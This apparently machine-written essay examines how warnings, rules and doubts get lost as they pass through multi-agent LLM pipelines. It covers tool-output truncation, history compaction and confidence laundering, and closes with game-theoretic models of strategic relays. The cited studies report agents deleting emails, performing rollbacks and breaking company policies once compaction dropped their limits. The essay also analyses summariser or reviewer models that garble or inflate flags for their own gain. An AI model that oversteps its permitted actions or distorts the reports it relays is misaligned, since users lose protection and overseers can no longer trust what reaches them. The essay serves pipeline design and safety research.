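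The table of messages saved at each interface shows where a flag disappears, and the single repairs show where restoring it changes the outcome. If a flag disappears at the summariser but restoring it to the reviewing model changes nothing, the reviewer may not be using it.

### Larger models and other tasks

The tax persists in newer small models. On MATH-500, it was 37.0 points for Gemma 4 12B, 22.5 for gpt-oss-20B and 10.0 for Granite 4.1 8B. The repair rule and the clause about relationships worked on all three. But the cause seems to have shifted. For Gemma 4 12B, the way the sender wrote its message changed the result by only about 1 point on average, while whether the receiving stage could reason changed it by 14.

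The tax may be much smaller outside mathematics. In four comparisons using two models, Bu and colleagues found taxes of 15.5 to 27.0 points on MATH-500 and −5.0 to 7.5 points on LastLetter, a simple non-mathematical task. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who split questions into subquestions for a model in the Claude family. Answering each subquestion in a separate context lowered average accuracy on four question-answering tasks from 85.6% to 81.8%. That experiment changed both the number of calls and the information available to each call, so it is only a rough comparison. The 40.5-point figure is clearly a poor estimate of what a release warning would lose, but the advice about where to show the original rests on the more general fact that a stage can't use evidence it never received.

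*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) analysed how research agents selected search results in 600 production traces. When a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned or used it in its next turn 57.1% of the time. When a search returned 5 to 41 results, the agent carried forward about a third of them. Agents also favoured recent material. With 200 to 400 web addresses in the context, 22.2% of their choices came from the ten newest, compared with 3.8% expected by chance. A warning that arrives early in a long investigation may therefore be less likely to be used than a later one.

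From these traces, Rong He builds a model of agents arranged in levels, each level summarising what the one below found. If N findings enter at the bottom and pass through k levels, the expected number that reach the top is

Y = C^k × N^(1 − δ)

Here C is the chance that a lone item survives one summary (0.571), and δ measures how much crowding lowers that chance (0.34). Of 100 findings, about 12 reach the top through one level of summary and 7 through two, so splitting them into smaller groups doesn't help in this model. If ten agents each summarise ten findings and another agent summarises their reports, crowding multiplies the chance of survival by 10^(−0.34) twice. This equals the 100^(−0.34) for one agent reading all 100, but the second summary also multiplies the chance by C again.

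These figures are not survival rates for warnings, because the measure counts every unused search result as lost, even when an agent correctly ignores an irrelevant page. The figures also come from agents reading search results, and an agent summarising another agent's report may behave differently.

### Notes about unfinished work

The findings on repeated summaries extend to frontier models. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra, in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent made eight attempts at a world and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents made one attempt each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models did worse in the chain. For four of them, including GPT-6 Astra, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent on its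 fourth attempt.

A person who knew the rules of a world could state them all in 300 characters. To find the cause of the loss, the study compared neighbouring conditions that differed in one respect. The table shows gpt-6.1-sol's average scores out of 5 in the later attempts, on the ten worlds where it lost the most.

| What the agent has from earlier attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| A note whose writer saw only the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
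| A note of the same length whose writer saw the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own history of all earlier attempts | 4.24 |

Repeated rewriting lowered the score by 3.47 − 1.65 = 1.82 points, and compressing the record once lowered it by 4.29 − 3.47 = 0.82. Changing agents did not lower it. The total loss across all 56 worlds was smaller, at 0.64 points, and notes written from the full record recovered 0.39 of that. The weaker gpt-5.6-terra recovered only 40% of its loss on its ten worst worlds, because it was also worse at summarising a full record.

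The agents lost the most points when a rule took several attempts to work out. For gpt-6.1-sol, the loss was 0.03 points in worlds that a single agent solved within two attempts and 1.01 points in worlds that it solved after the fourth attempt or never solved. When a note stated a fact correctly, the next note kept it 89% of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. A subagent investigating an intermittent fault could lose evidence in the same way, for instance by not mentioning a brief delay that a later agent would have recognised as the first sign of data loss.

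This result is consistent with the repair rule, because in both cases the original helps a stage whose own input is incomplete. Showing the record to the agent writing the next short note helped because earlier notes in the chain had dropped observations, which the record restored. In Bu and colleagues' pipeline, the condensing stage's input was still complete.

The study recommends keeping the raw record outside the agents' working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. If that isn't possible, longer notes are the next best option. Raising the note limit to 1,500 characters increased gpt-6.1-sol's score from 1.65 to 3.83, but raising it to 3,000 brought no further gain. The worlds were synthetic, so the size of these effects may differ in real software work.

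### Losses before any model reads the message

Some information is lost before a model can select it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* examined an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux kernel activity. The software around the agent truncated about a third of its tool results, although even the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the model's context window.

Whether information survived depended on its position in the text. In the shortened results, an early list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and a later one in 4.7%. Faults that appeared in the early list were diagnosed correctly 40 to 55 times out of 60, compared with 0 to 24 times for faults that appeared only in the later list. This suggests that the cuts caused wrong answers, but the two kinds of fault may also have differed in difficulty.

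A controlled experiment reintroduced the cuts while keeping the model, tools and task the same. The agent found the cause in 15 of 15 runs with the cuts and 14 of 15 without them, but the median number of tool calls was 68 with the cuts, up from 53. When the researchers reversed the order of the fields, so that the cut removed the faulty process from every list, the agent still found the cause in all 15 runs but needed 76 calls. The faulty process was the busiest in the recording, so it also appeared near the top of other tables.

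A less noticeable fault leaves no such second route. In one recording from a production system, the cut removed all 128 entries in the list that contained the culprit. The agent named the culprit in none of five runs with the cut and in three of six without it. That is too few runs to establish how much the cuts reduced accuracy, but the deletion is certain and would affect any model, however capable.

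The study found that two of seven agent frameworks have general-purpose code that shortens text without regard to its structure. langchain-core keeps only the first 500 characters, and smolagents deletes the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters. A flag at the start of a report would survive both, but one in the middle could disappear. A safer method is to remove whole records and state how many are missing. Because the cutting is mechanical, a designer can test it without running a model, by sending an oversized report through the software and checking that the flag is still there.

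The same system also lost findings when workers, the agents handling parts of an investigation, stopped early or did not report. In a set of 554 workers, 51% stopped exactly at their limit on tool-calling turns, and 98 passed on nothing. The next stage treated those 98 as if they had found nothing. In the release pipeline, each worker should therefore report either a defect or "no defect found". The software should flag any missing report so that the manager doesn't mistake an unfinished inspection for a clean one.

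## Keeping rules, doubts and severity through summaries and reviews

A pipeline can finish its task and still lose the part of the signal that the designer cared about, even when every worker reports and no software cuts the text short. The next agent can continue the work from a summary that gives only the goal, the progress so far and the next step. The summary can therefore leave out the rule for raising a flag, the first model's doubts about a finding or the seriousness of the defect without interrupting the work. A designer who checks only whether the pipeline finishes won't notice the loss.

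### Rules that disappear during compaction

Agents often lose rules through compaction, in which software replaces an agent's working history with a shorter summary, usually written by the agent itself, when its context fills up. The first model in the release pipeline might write several such summaries while inspecting a large codebase. The designer's instruction to flag any defect that could lose customer data would remain available only if the model copied it into each summary or the software kept it elsewhere.

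Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with an email assistant in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the software compacted the agent's history once it exceeded 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without approving any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted some after compaction in 30 of them.

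The summary contained the rule in 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was present (8%). When the user's next message repeated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the rule explains most of the failures, but an agent can also break a rule that is in its context. The sessions came from only 20 random seeds, each with five versions of the scripted message, so these percentages are less precise than they would be with 100 independent trials.

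Wang and colleagues measured how common the loss is by writing 15 such rules and inserting them into long histories of chats, tool use and web research. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the rules on average. This average isn't a reliable rate for current products, because it includes several small models and two methods that write no summary. The chat histories also consisted of about 128 separate conversations joined together, so a summariser could have treated a rule from the first one as out of date, even though it began "For the rest of this session". This last objection doesn't apply to another 126 rules, which people had written in GitHub issues that coding agents then worked on. No method kept more than 28.6% of those rules.

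Retention was higher with shorter histories. In the tool-use setting, it reached about 90% with 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew. Stronger wording also helped, but not enough, as calling a rule important raised retention from 9.1% to only 22.0% with one of the summarisers.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow a company policy after software compacts their history into a summary. Each of the nine tasks starts with a policy, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. The agent does ordinary work until the history is compacted, then receives a request that would break the policy. Seven models never broke a policy that was still in view, but they broke one in 30% of runs after compaction. The rate was 0% for GLM-5.1 and 59% for both DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5, with 27 runs per model. Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short. In a separate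 test, raising the limit from 15 to 300 words increased the share of summaries that kept the policy from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%.

The increase also depended on the type of policy. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for policies specific to one company, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models tend to refuse requests that break such norms anyway. A designer's signalling rule is closer to a company-specific policy, because a model can't have learned in training which defects this company wants flagged, even if it has learned that losing customer data is bad.

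Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five company policies. The table shows how often the acting model broke the policy, with 15 runs per cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed immune to compaction, but it broke the policy in about half of the runs in which another model wrote the summary. Chen concludes that the summariser determines the violation rate, not the acting model. The table only partly supports this, because Claude broke the policy about a third as often as DeepSeek when both acted on DeepSeek's summaries. Still, the main lesson for designers is that they need to test the summariser separately, as well as the acting model.

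### Good scores with missing rules

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that agents that lost their rules often did no worse at their tasks, which makes the loss hard to detect. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex long tasks, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch, and varied how long the history could grow before compaction. At the shortest setting, 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. At the longest, 380,000 tokens, the three models averaged between 0.7 and 2.0 compactions.

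The scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, hardly changed. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored only 0.38 on reproducing papers at the shortest setting, compared with about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

The program-rebuilding task came with three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a rule can't be recovered once it is left out.

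GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Some of the increase over time may come from this difference, if most of the runs that reached a tenth compaction used the models that leave out more rules.

Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to where the information is stored. An agent that forgets its progress can reread its own files, but the three rules existed only in its context. Their experiment doesn't show that the missing rules led to cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction. The evidence that a missing rule changes behaviour comes from the inbox sessions and Chen's policies.

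In the release pipeline, the first model's error rates might hold only for short inspections. Suppose that half of all releases are large enough to trigger compaction, and that the model then loses the rule and raises no flags. A flag would still mean a 50% risk of a defect, but a clean page would mean a 6.0% risk rather than 1.2%. A designer who measured the model only on small releases would still publish the 90% and 10% figures. The test set needs some releases large enough to make the model compact its history, preferably several times.

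### Shortening a history without dropping its limits

Compaction shortens a history and also omits information from it, and either effect could cause the violations. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these possible causes in *The Missing Boundary*, using simulated workplace tasks. In one task, an agent may prepare to roll back a faulty software release but must wait for the release owner's approval before performing the rollback. Partway through, a tool that performs the rollback becomes available, but the agent can still follow the permitted procedure. Five models attempted four such tasks five times each, under three conditions.

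| What the agent could see | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| The full history | 0 of 100 |
| A summary that kept the limits | 0 of 100 |
| A summary that left out the limits | 87 of 100 |

Shortening did no detectable harm as long as the summary kept the limits. Designers can therefore use summaries, but they need to control what the summaries leave out.

To get the 87%, Ying and colleagues deliberately removed the limits and chose four tasks in which agents had often crossed them, so the figure doesn't estimate how often compaction causes violations. Across the ten tasks they chose from, the violation rate was 62% without the limits, ranging from 30% to 92% depending on the model, and zero with the limits restored. But in another set of six tasks, agents crossed a limit in 9.3% of runs when they had the means to do so, even though the limits were in the context. As with the inbox rule,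 keeping a limit in the context makes violations much less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Missing limits caused no violations when the agent had no tool for crossing them. An agent that has lost a rule against deleting data, for example, still needs a tool to delete it. Withholding tools does not protect a release warning in the same way, because a model that has lost its rule for raising flags does damage by staying silent.

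### Storing the rules outside the summary

One repair is to store the rules separately, so that the summariser never handles them. In the version Wang and colleagues built, a small model (Qwen3.5-9B) reads each user message and adds any lasting rule it finds to a list. After every compaction, the software attaches the list to the new summary.

The next table compares this with ordinary compaction, using averages over several summarisers. Wang and colleagues measured compliance by asking a model to choose between two responses, one of which followed the rule, so guessing would score 50%. The last column shows compliance when they placed the rule directly after the summary.

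| Setting | Rules kept in the summary | Rules kept in the list | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, summary and list | Compliance, rule restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

The list nearly closes the gap, and building it took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. Prompting the summariser to look out for rules worked much less well, and retention in chats stayed below 40%.

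Chen tested a similar repair that reinserts the policy after each compaction. It added about 47 tokens and eliminated violations after ordinary compaction in all seven models. Chen also found that the effect of compaction depended on where the original policy was placed. Compaction caused no additional violations when the policy was in the system message, which the software left unchanged. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the policy was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was a tool output.

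A designer who knows the rule beforehand can therefore put it in the system prompt of every agent that has to follow it, without using an extraction model. Anthropic's review service does this with the text of REVIEW.md. The extraction model is useful for rules that arise during the work, such as when the release manager writes that any fault in the payment module should halt the release. It reads only user messages, so the designer would have to extend it to instructions that agents send each other. The list also needs a way to drop rules the user has withdrawn.

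Saving the complete history in a file is a weaker solution. Salle and colleagues tried this as one of five compaction methods and found no improvement in task scores. Rules pose a further problem, because little in an agent's context would prompt it to search the file for an instruction that the summary left out.

### Prohibitions and requirements

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of these instructions according to one judge model and 75.5% according to another. It dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

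This may not mean that prohibitions are more fragile than requirements. The summaries also dropped 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and many of these tell the agent to do something, such as running the tests before each commit. The clearer division is between instructions about how to work and instructions that describe the product, which an agent can partly recover from its files.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared prohibitions with requirements. It used no compaction, so the rules stayed in the context as the conversation grew. In simulated debugging sessions, agents had to follow three requirements and five prohibitions, all about formatting. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but included a required incident number every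 time.

The other results fit the paper's title less neatly. Gamage has figures for each rule from only four of the twelve models, and in those models most of the other prohibitions held at around 90% or better. The main exception was Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks, which fell to 53% by turn 25. Qwen 3.5 often failed a requirement, ending its responses with the prescribed marker in fewer than half of the trials at every depth. Gemma 4 broke almost no rules of either kind. The message that tested the rules also asked for a detailed incident report, which lends itself to bullet points.

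Another possible explanation is that the agent follows the pattern of its own earlier responses. An agent that has written the incident number in ten responses can see ten examples of what to write next, while obeying a ban leaves no such example. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from fading attention to the original policy.

The evidence is too thin to say that prohibitions generally decay faster than requirements, but software can check for a requirement that has a visible result. Instead of telling relays never to omit a serious defect, the designer could require every report to include a "Serious defect" line marked "yes", "no" or "unknown". Software could detect a missing line, whereas a report that omits a defect looks the same as one with no defect to report. None of these studies tested such a replacement, and a relay could still write "no" by default,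 so the designer would also need to check that the line is accurate.

### How a tentative finding becomes a firm one

A pipeline can keep every rule and still pass on a finding with more certainty than the first model had. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this confidence laundering and attribute it to the interface. A search tool accepts one query and a form field accepts one value, so an agent that is unsure which of several options is right has to choose one. The next agent receives a result that looks clean and complete, and tends to trust it too much.

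Their example is an agent choosing among three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. If the agent sends the most probable query, the tool receives exactly the same text in both cases. In symbols, let π be the agent's probabilities over the options and Φ the rule that picks the top one. Then

Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂) even though π₁ ≠ π₂

If an agent gives the same output for a close decision and a clear one, a later stage that sees only the output must estimate the same level of doubt for both. This follows from logic alone. A later stage with access to the source can judge the finding afresh, but it still can't tell how close the first agent's decision was. Only measurement can show whether later agents trust such outputs too much.

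The loss can be serious. The first model raises 180 flags per 1,000 releases, and half are correct. Suppose the model could divide the 180 into firm and tentative flags as follows.

| Flags | Number | Releases with a defect | Risk | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 90 | 75 | 83% | Halt |
| Tentative | 90 | 15 | 17% | Ship |
| Not distinguished | 180 | 90 | 50% | Halt |

If the page shows only a flag, the manager halts all 180 flagged releases, 90 of which are sound. If it also shows which flags are firm, the manager halts only the 90 with firm flags, 15 of which are sound. The manager then ships 15 more defective releases but avoids 75 needless halts. With the loss values used earlier, the total loss falls from 113 to 73.

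### What it takes to pass on a doubt

The simplest way to carry a doubt is to attach a probability to the finding, which later stages can combine with new evidence. Suppose the reviewing model runs a test that fails three times as often on defective releases as on sound ones, and the test's errors are unrelated to the first model's. If the test fails, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a defect by three. A tentative finding goes from 17% to 37.5%, which is enough to halt the release, and a firm one goes from 83% to 94%. A reviewer that received only "defect found" would have to start from 50% in both cases and would arrive at 75%.

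This works only if the number matches real frequencies. Of the findings that the first model rates at 17%, about 17% should turn out to be real defects, and the designer can check this on old releases. The relays must then copy the number, and the reviewing model needs instructions for using it. A number has an advantage over words such as "may" and "probably", because software can compare it before and after each hop.

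Shi and colleagues argue that a single number is often not enough, because it gives the degree of doubt without the reason. If the first model couldn't determine whether a fault loses data or only delays it, the reviewer should run a test to find out. If the model couldn't open one of the files, the reviewer should open it. A fuller message would therefore give the main alternatives with their probabilities and identify the missing evidence, which could still fit in two or three lines.

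Their own proposal is to pass on part of the model's hidden state, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. They tested this with Qwen-1.5B, a small model that answered multi-step questions with the help of a web search. For each question, they sampled 20 answers, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all 20 answers mean the same thing, H is zero. Questions with high entropy counted as doubtful. A classifier then had to identify the doubtful questions from what the first model passed on.

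| Passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen doubtful question above a randomly chosen stable one, so guessing gives 0.5. The answer alone gave little indication of doubt. Describing the doubt in words worked better than giving it a score, which fits the argument that doubt has more than one dimension.

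The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Under a strict definition that the paper also reports, about 79% of the questions were doubtful. If the classifier used the same definition, always answering "doubtful" would have been about as accurate as using the written description. The entropy measures only how consistent the model's answers are, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times would count as certain.

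The experiment also tests only whether a classifier can detect doubt, while a designer needs to know whether a reviewer would act on it. The paper does include a chart in which an uncertainty signal makes several language models less overconfident, but this is weak evidence because the paper doesn't describe the experiment behind the chart.

Hidden states are impractical for many pipelines because providers of commercial models often don't expose them, another model may be unable to interpret them, and a release manager can't read them. A designer can instead use the sampling method, running the first model 20 times on the same release and passing on how many runs raised a flag. "Flagged in 11 of 20 runs" is easy to copy and hard to mistake for certainty. The repeated runs make the inspection about 20 times as expensive, and the designer still has to learn from old releases what risk 11 out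 of 20 represents.

### Severity drawn towards the middle

A flag may also arrive with its severity changed. Fernandez studied a related problem, "semantic register compression", in chains of three agents (a collector, an evaluator and a decider). Messages about quite different cases become more alike as agents rewrite them. Fernandez measured this with the embedding distances described earlier, and also found that the chain's verdicts shifted towards the middle labels.

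The size of the effect is uncertain. The corrected figures for the compression are 10.3%, 28.2% and 9.1%. The samples were small and the largest figure is about three times the smallest, so a designer can't use any of them as an error rate. The study gives a reason to test for a pull towards the middle, but it doesn't prove that other pipelines have one.

Pulling severity grades toward the middle does more damage than shifting them all uniformly. Suppose the first model grades 100 findings, and a relay then changes half of the critical ones and half of the minor ones to "moderate".

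| Grade | Findings before the relay | Of these, worth a halt | Findings after the relay | Of these, worth a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 30 | 24 (80%) | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Moderate | 40 | 8 (20%) | 70 | 20 (29%) |
| Minor | 30 | 0 (0%) | 15 | 0 (0%) |

Before the relay, a manager who halts for critical findings catches 24 of the 32 defects that justify halting. Afterwards, the manager catches 12. The other 12 are now among 70 moderate findings, where the risk is just below the 30% threshold. The manager could correct for a known uniform shift, but can't separate the findings that are now mixed together in the moderate group. The average grade is the same before and after, so a test has to compare each finding's original and final grades to detect the problem.

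Stronger contrast is useful only if the right findings end up at each extreme. The verdicts became biased in the variant of Fernandez's chain that increased the distance between messages. A designer who tells a reviewing model to argue that every finding is serious could get a similar result, with more vivid pages but too many minor defects graded as critical.

### Why a late review catches less

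In the financial-report pipeline that Singh and Pawar tested, a check caught about three quarters of planted false numbers after the first stage but about a tenth after the third. This result gives little support for expecting the last reviewer to notice a wrong grade or a false statement.

Some of the numbers had dropped out of the text by then, but that explains only part of the decline because most were still there. A likely reason for the rest is that an error becomes harder to recognise once other statements depend on it. A false revenue figure conflicts with the company's accounts, but if a later agent calculates a growth rate from it, the two numbers agree. The study covers only false numbers in financial reports, so other kinds of error may be easier or harder to catch.

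Severity grades could fail in the same way. Suppose the subagent only suspects that a faulty function is unused but reports this as fact. The summariser then reasonably grades the defect as minor. Because the grade fits the explanation, the reviewing model has no reason to object unless it can also see the code. A check directly after the subagent's report could search the code for calls to the function before the summariser grades the defect.

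## Allowing for relays with aims of their own

The losses described so far can happen without benefiting any relay, but a relay may also do better when the reader believes one thing rather than another. A summariser might have learned in training that users rate calm pages highly, or a reviewing model might score better when managers act on its warnings. Economists have worked out when such an intermediary would pass a message on unchanged. How well their results fit language models depends mostly on who moves first.

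### Who moves when

In Arieli and colleagues' model, the sender sets its signalling rule first, and each mediator then sets its own, knowing the rules already chosen. They all choose before the state arises, so the rules carry no information about it and a mediator can only garble what it receives.

In the model, a mediator may merge messages or add random noise to them. By assumption, it leaves a message unchanged unless garbling it makes the mediator strictly better off.

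We write q for the manager's posterior probability of a defect. A participant's payoff function v(q) gives their average payoff when the manager holds belief q and takes the best action given that belief. The designer's function is v_S, and each mediator has its own, v_M.

### What a single mediator passes on

Suppose the sender's two messages would give the reader posteriors of q₁ and q₂. A mediator that blends the messages produces a posterior between the two. If it passes them on unchanged, its average payoff lies on the straight line between the points (q₁, v_M(q₁)) and (q₂, v_M(q₂)). If it blends them, its payoff is the value of the curve v_M at the blended belief. The mediator therefore gains from blending only where the curve lies above the line.

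Two beliefs are affine dominating for the mediator if the curve never does this. In symbols, for every weight α between 0 and 1,

α v_M(q₁) + (1 − α) v_M(q₂) ≥ v_M(αq₁ + (1 − α)q₂)

With more than two states, the definition uses as many beliefs as there are states, and a plane replaces the line.

Arieli and colleagues prove that the sender's best payoff with one mediator is

max Σ αₖ v_S(qₖ)

where the beliefs qₖ must be affine dominating for the mediator and their average, weighted by αₖ, must equal the prior. The sender never needs more messages than there are states. In the best equilibrium the mediator garbles nothing, because the sender has already chosen messages that it has no reason to blend.

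Without a mediator, the sender solves the same problem but can choose any beliefs that average to the prior. Adding a mediator only removes options, so it never helps the sender. The sender's best payoff is still at least that of silence, because a message that reveals nothing has no information for the mediator to garble.

A mediator can force the sender to reveal more than the sender would like. In one of the paper's examples, the prior is 50% and the sender would ideally produce posteriors of 20% and 80%. The mediator would blend these, so the sender's best option is 14% and 80%, a slightly more informative pair that the mediator leaves alone.

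It can also force the sender to reveal less, as in this invented example, which is not from the paper. A quarter of releases are defective. The designer's payoff is q², where q is the manager's belief that a release is defective. The designer therefore wants the manager to be as well informed as possible, because the average squared error of the manager's belief is 0.25 minus the average of q². The only relay is a reviewing model whose payoff is 3q² − 2q³. This payoff rises most steeply around a belief of 50% and levels off near certainty. A reviewer might have such a payoff if it scores well when managers take its warnings seriously but gains little from making them sure.

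Suppose the designer's messages produce beliefs of 0 and b. The line between these points on the reviewer's curve lies on or above the curve if

3b − 2b² ≥ 3q − 2q² for every q between 0 and b

The right-hand side rises until q reaches 0.75 and then falls, so the condition holds only if b is at most 0.75. Belief b arises in a share 0.25/b of cases, which gives the designer 0.25/b × b² = 0.25b. The best choice is b = 0.75. (Raising the lower belief above 0 would only reduce the designer's payoff.)

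| What the manager learns | Manager's beliefs | Reviewer's payoff | Designer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 in 75% of cases, 1 in 25% | 0.250 | 0.2500 |
| As much as the reviewer will pass on | 0 in 67%, 0.75 in 33% | 0.281 | 0.1875 |
| Nothing | 0.25 in all cases | 0.156 | 0.0625 |

If the designer sent the full truth about 1,000 releases, the reviewer would keep all 250 correct flags and add flags to about 83 of the 750 sound releases. A flagged release would then have a 75% chance of being faulty. The reviewer would gain because managers would take all 333 flags seriously, and the designer would lose a third of what full disclosure would have added over silence.

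A relay with a different aim doesn't always leave the designer worse off. Suppose the designer only cared how often the manager's belief reached 0.5, like the prosecutor who wanted convictions. The ideal messages would produce beliefs of 0 and 0.5, each half of the time, and this reviewer would pass them on unchanged. If the designer sent the full truth instead, the reviewer would turn it into beliefs of 0 and 0.75, and only a third of releases would reach the threshold, so this designer does better by anticipating the reviewer than by telling it everything.

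### How a second mediator can help

Adding a second mediator can raise the sender's payoff, although adding the first never does. In Arieli and colleagues' simplest example, the prior is 50% and the sender does best when the reader learns the truth. We can call the first mediator the summariser and the second the reviewer. Without the reviewer, the summariser would blend the messages so that the reader's belief was 25% in two thirds of cases and 100% in the rest.

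The reviewer gets nothing from a belief of 25% and would garble such a message further. The only informative pairs of beliefs it passes on have one very close to 0 and the other very close to 1. The summariser therefore can't secure the outcome it wanted, and its best remaining option is to reveal everything. The reviewer passes that on, so the full truth arrives. Neither mediator values accuracy, and the summariser refrains from garbling only because the reviewer would undo its gain.

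In another of the paper's examples, two mediators make a yes-or-no flag useless, but a message with three levels still works. The prior is now 25%. The reviewer leaves messages alone if all the beliefs they produce are at most 50%, if all are at least 50%, or if the only beliefs are 0%, 50% and 100%. The sender wants beliefs of 50%. Beliefs of 0% or 50% are worth nothing to the summariser, and a belief of 100% is worth six times as much as a belief of 25%.

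The summariser can always blend everything into one uninformative message, which leaves the reader with a 25% belief that a release is defective. Passing the messages on is at least as good for the summariser only if the sender makes the reader certain of a defect in at least one sixth of cases. Of 600 releases, 150 are defective. The sender reports 100 of these as certain defects, puts the other 50 in a middle group with 50 sound releases, and reports the remaining 400 releases as sound. The beliefs average to 25%, and both mediators pass all three messages on, so the sender gets the 50% belief in one sixth of cases.

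With only two messages, the sender could do no better than staying silent. The same would be true without the reviewer, because the summariser would then blend the middle group with some of the sound releases to produce more beliefs of 25%.

For longer chains, Arieli and colleagues work backwards from the reader. At each mediator, they keep only the distributions of beliefs that neither that mediator nor any later one would garble. The sender then chooses the best of those that remain. No one yet knows whether a finite number of messages is always enough, even with two mediators and two states. The method fails when a chain branches, as many pipelines do.

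### A player or a fixed channel

These results need mediators that choose their behaviour after seeing the sender's rule. Most language-model relays do the opposite. Their weights and prompts are usually in place before the designer writes the signalling rule, so they don't respond to it. Such a relay is better described as a noisy channel, a fixed table Q that gives the probability of each outgoing message y for each incoming message x. If σ is the designer's rule, the reader in effect faces the rule

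P(y | state) = Σₓ σ(x | state) Q(y | x)

The advice to the designer can reverse depending on whether the relay chooses its behaviour strategically or is a fixed channel. In the invented example, the reviewer adds a flag to one in nine clean messages. If it is strategic, the designer can add the false flags first, and the reviewer then adds none. If it is fixed, it keeps adding flags at the same rate whatever the designer does. Sending it the full truth still gives the designer 0.1875, but sending it the version with false flags lowers the belief after a flag to 61% and the payoff to 0.153. Adding a second relay would not change a fixed relay's behaviour either.

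The strategic model fits better when someone retunes a relay after the rule is in place. Suppose product managers complain about halted releases, and the team that owns the summariser edits its prompt until the complaints stop. The team has then moved second, and the summariser carries out the team's aim. Continued training that rewards the relay for the pipeline's final outcome could have the same effect.

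A relay that can read the rule might also respond to it. If the prompt says that any flag halts the release, the relay may treat flags differently than if they only went into a log. Its weights are still fixed, but Q now depends on the policy text, so error rates measured under one policy may not hold under the next. Hiding the policy may not solve the problem if the relay has aims of its own. Arieli and colleagues discuss a model by Kosenko in which the mediator chooses without seeing the sender's rule, and that model always has an equilibrium in which no information gets through.

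The assumption that mediators can only garble a signal fails when they have their own evidence. Murra-Anton and Serrano (2023), in *Mediated (Anti)Persuasive Communication*, study a mediator with private information. The reader gains from what the mediator adds only if this information scores above zero on a measure of accuracy that the paper introduces. A reviewing model that runs its own tests is in this position, so a designer would need to know how good those tests are as well as the reviewer's aims.

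### Designing a signal for a noisy relay

If the relay is a known channel, the designer can choose the rule to account for the relay's errors. Tsakas and Tsakas (2021) analyse this for the prosecutor and the judge in *Noisy persuasion*. The figures below apply the idea to the original example and do not come from their paper.

The prior probability of guilt is 30%, and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. At least half of those convicted must be guilty, so the conviction rate can be at most twice the share of all defendants who are guilty and convicted. Without noise, all the guilty can be convicted, so the limit is 60%. If a clerk reverses one report in ten, guilty defendants with incriminating reports make up at most 27% of all defendants, and the limit falls to 54%. To reach it, the prosecutor has to send a stronger signal than he would send directly, incriminating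 36% of innocent defendants instead of 43%, because the clerk will add some false reports. If the clerk reverses more than 30% of reports, no reporting rule can persuade the judge to convict.

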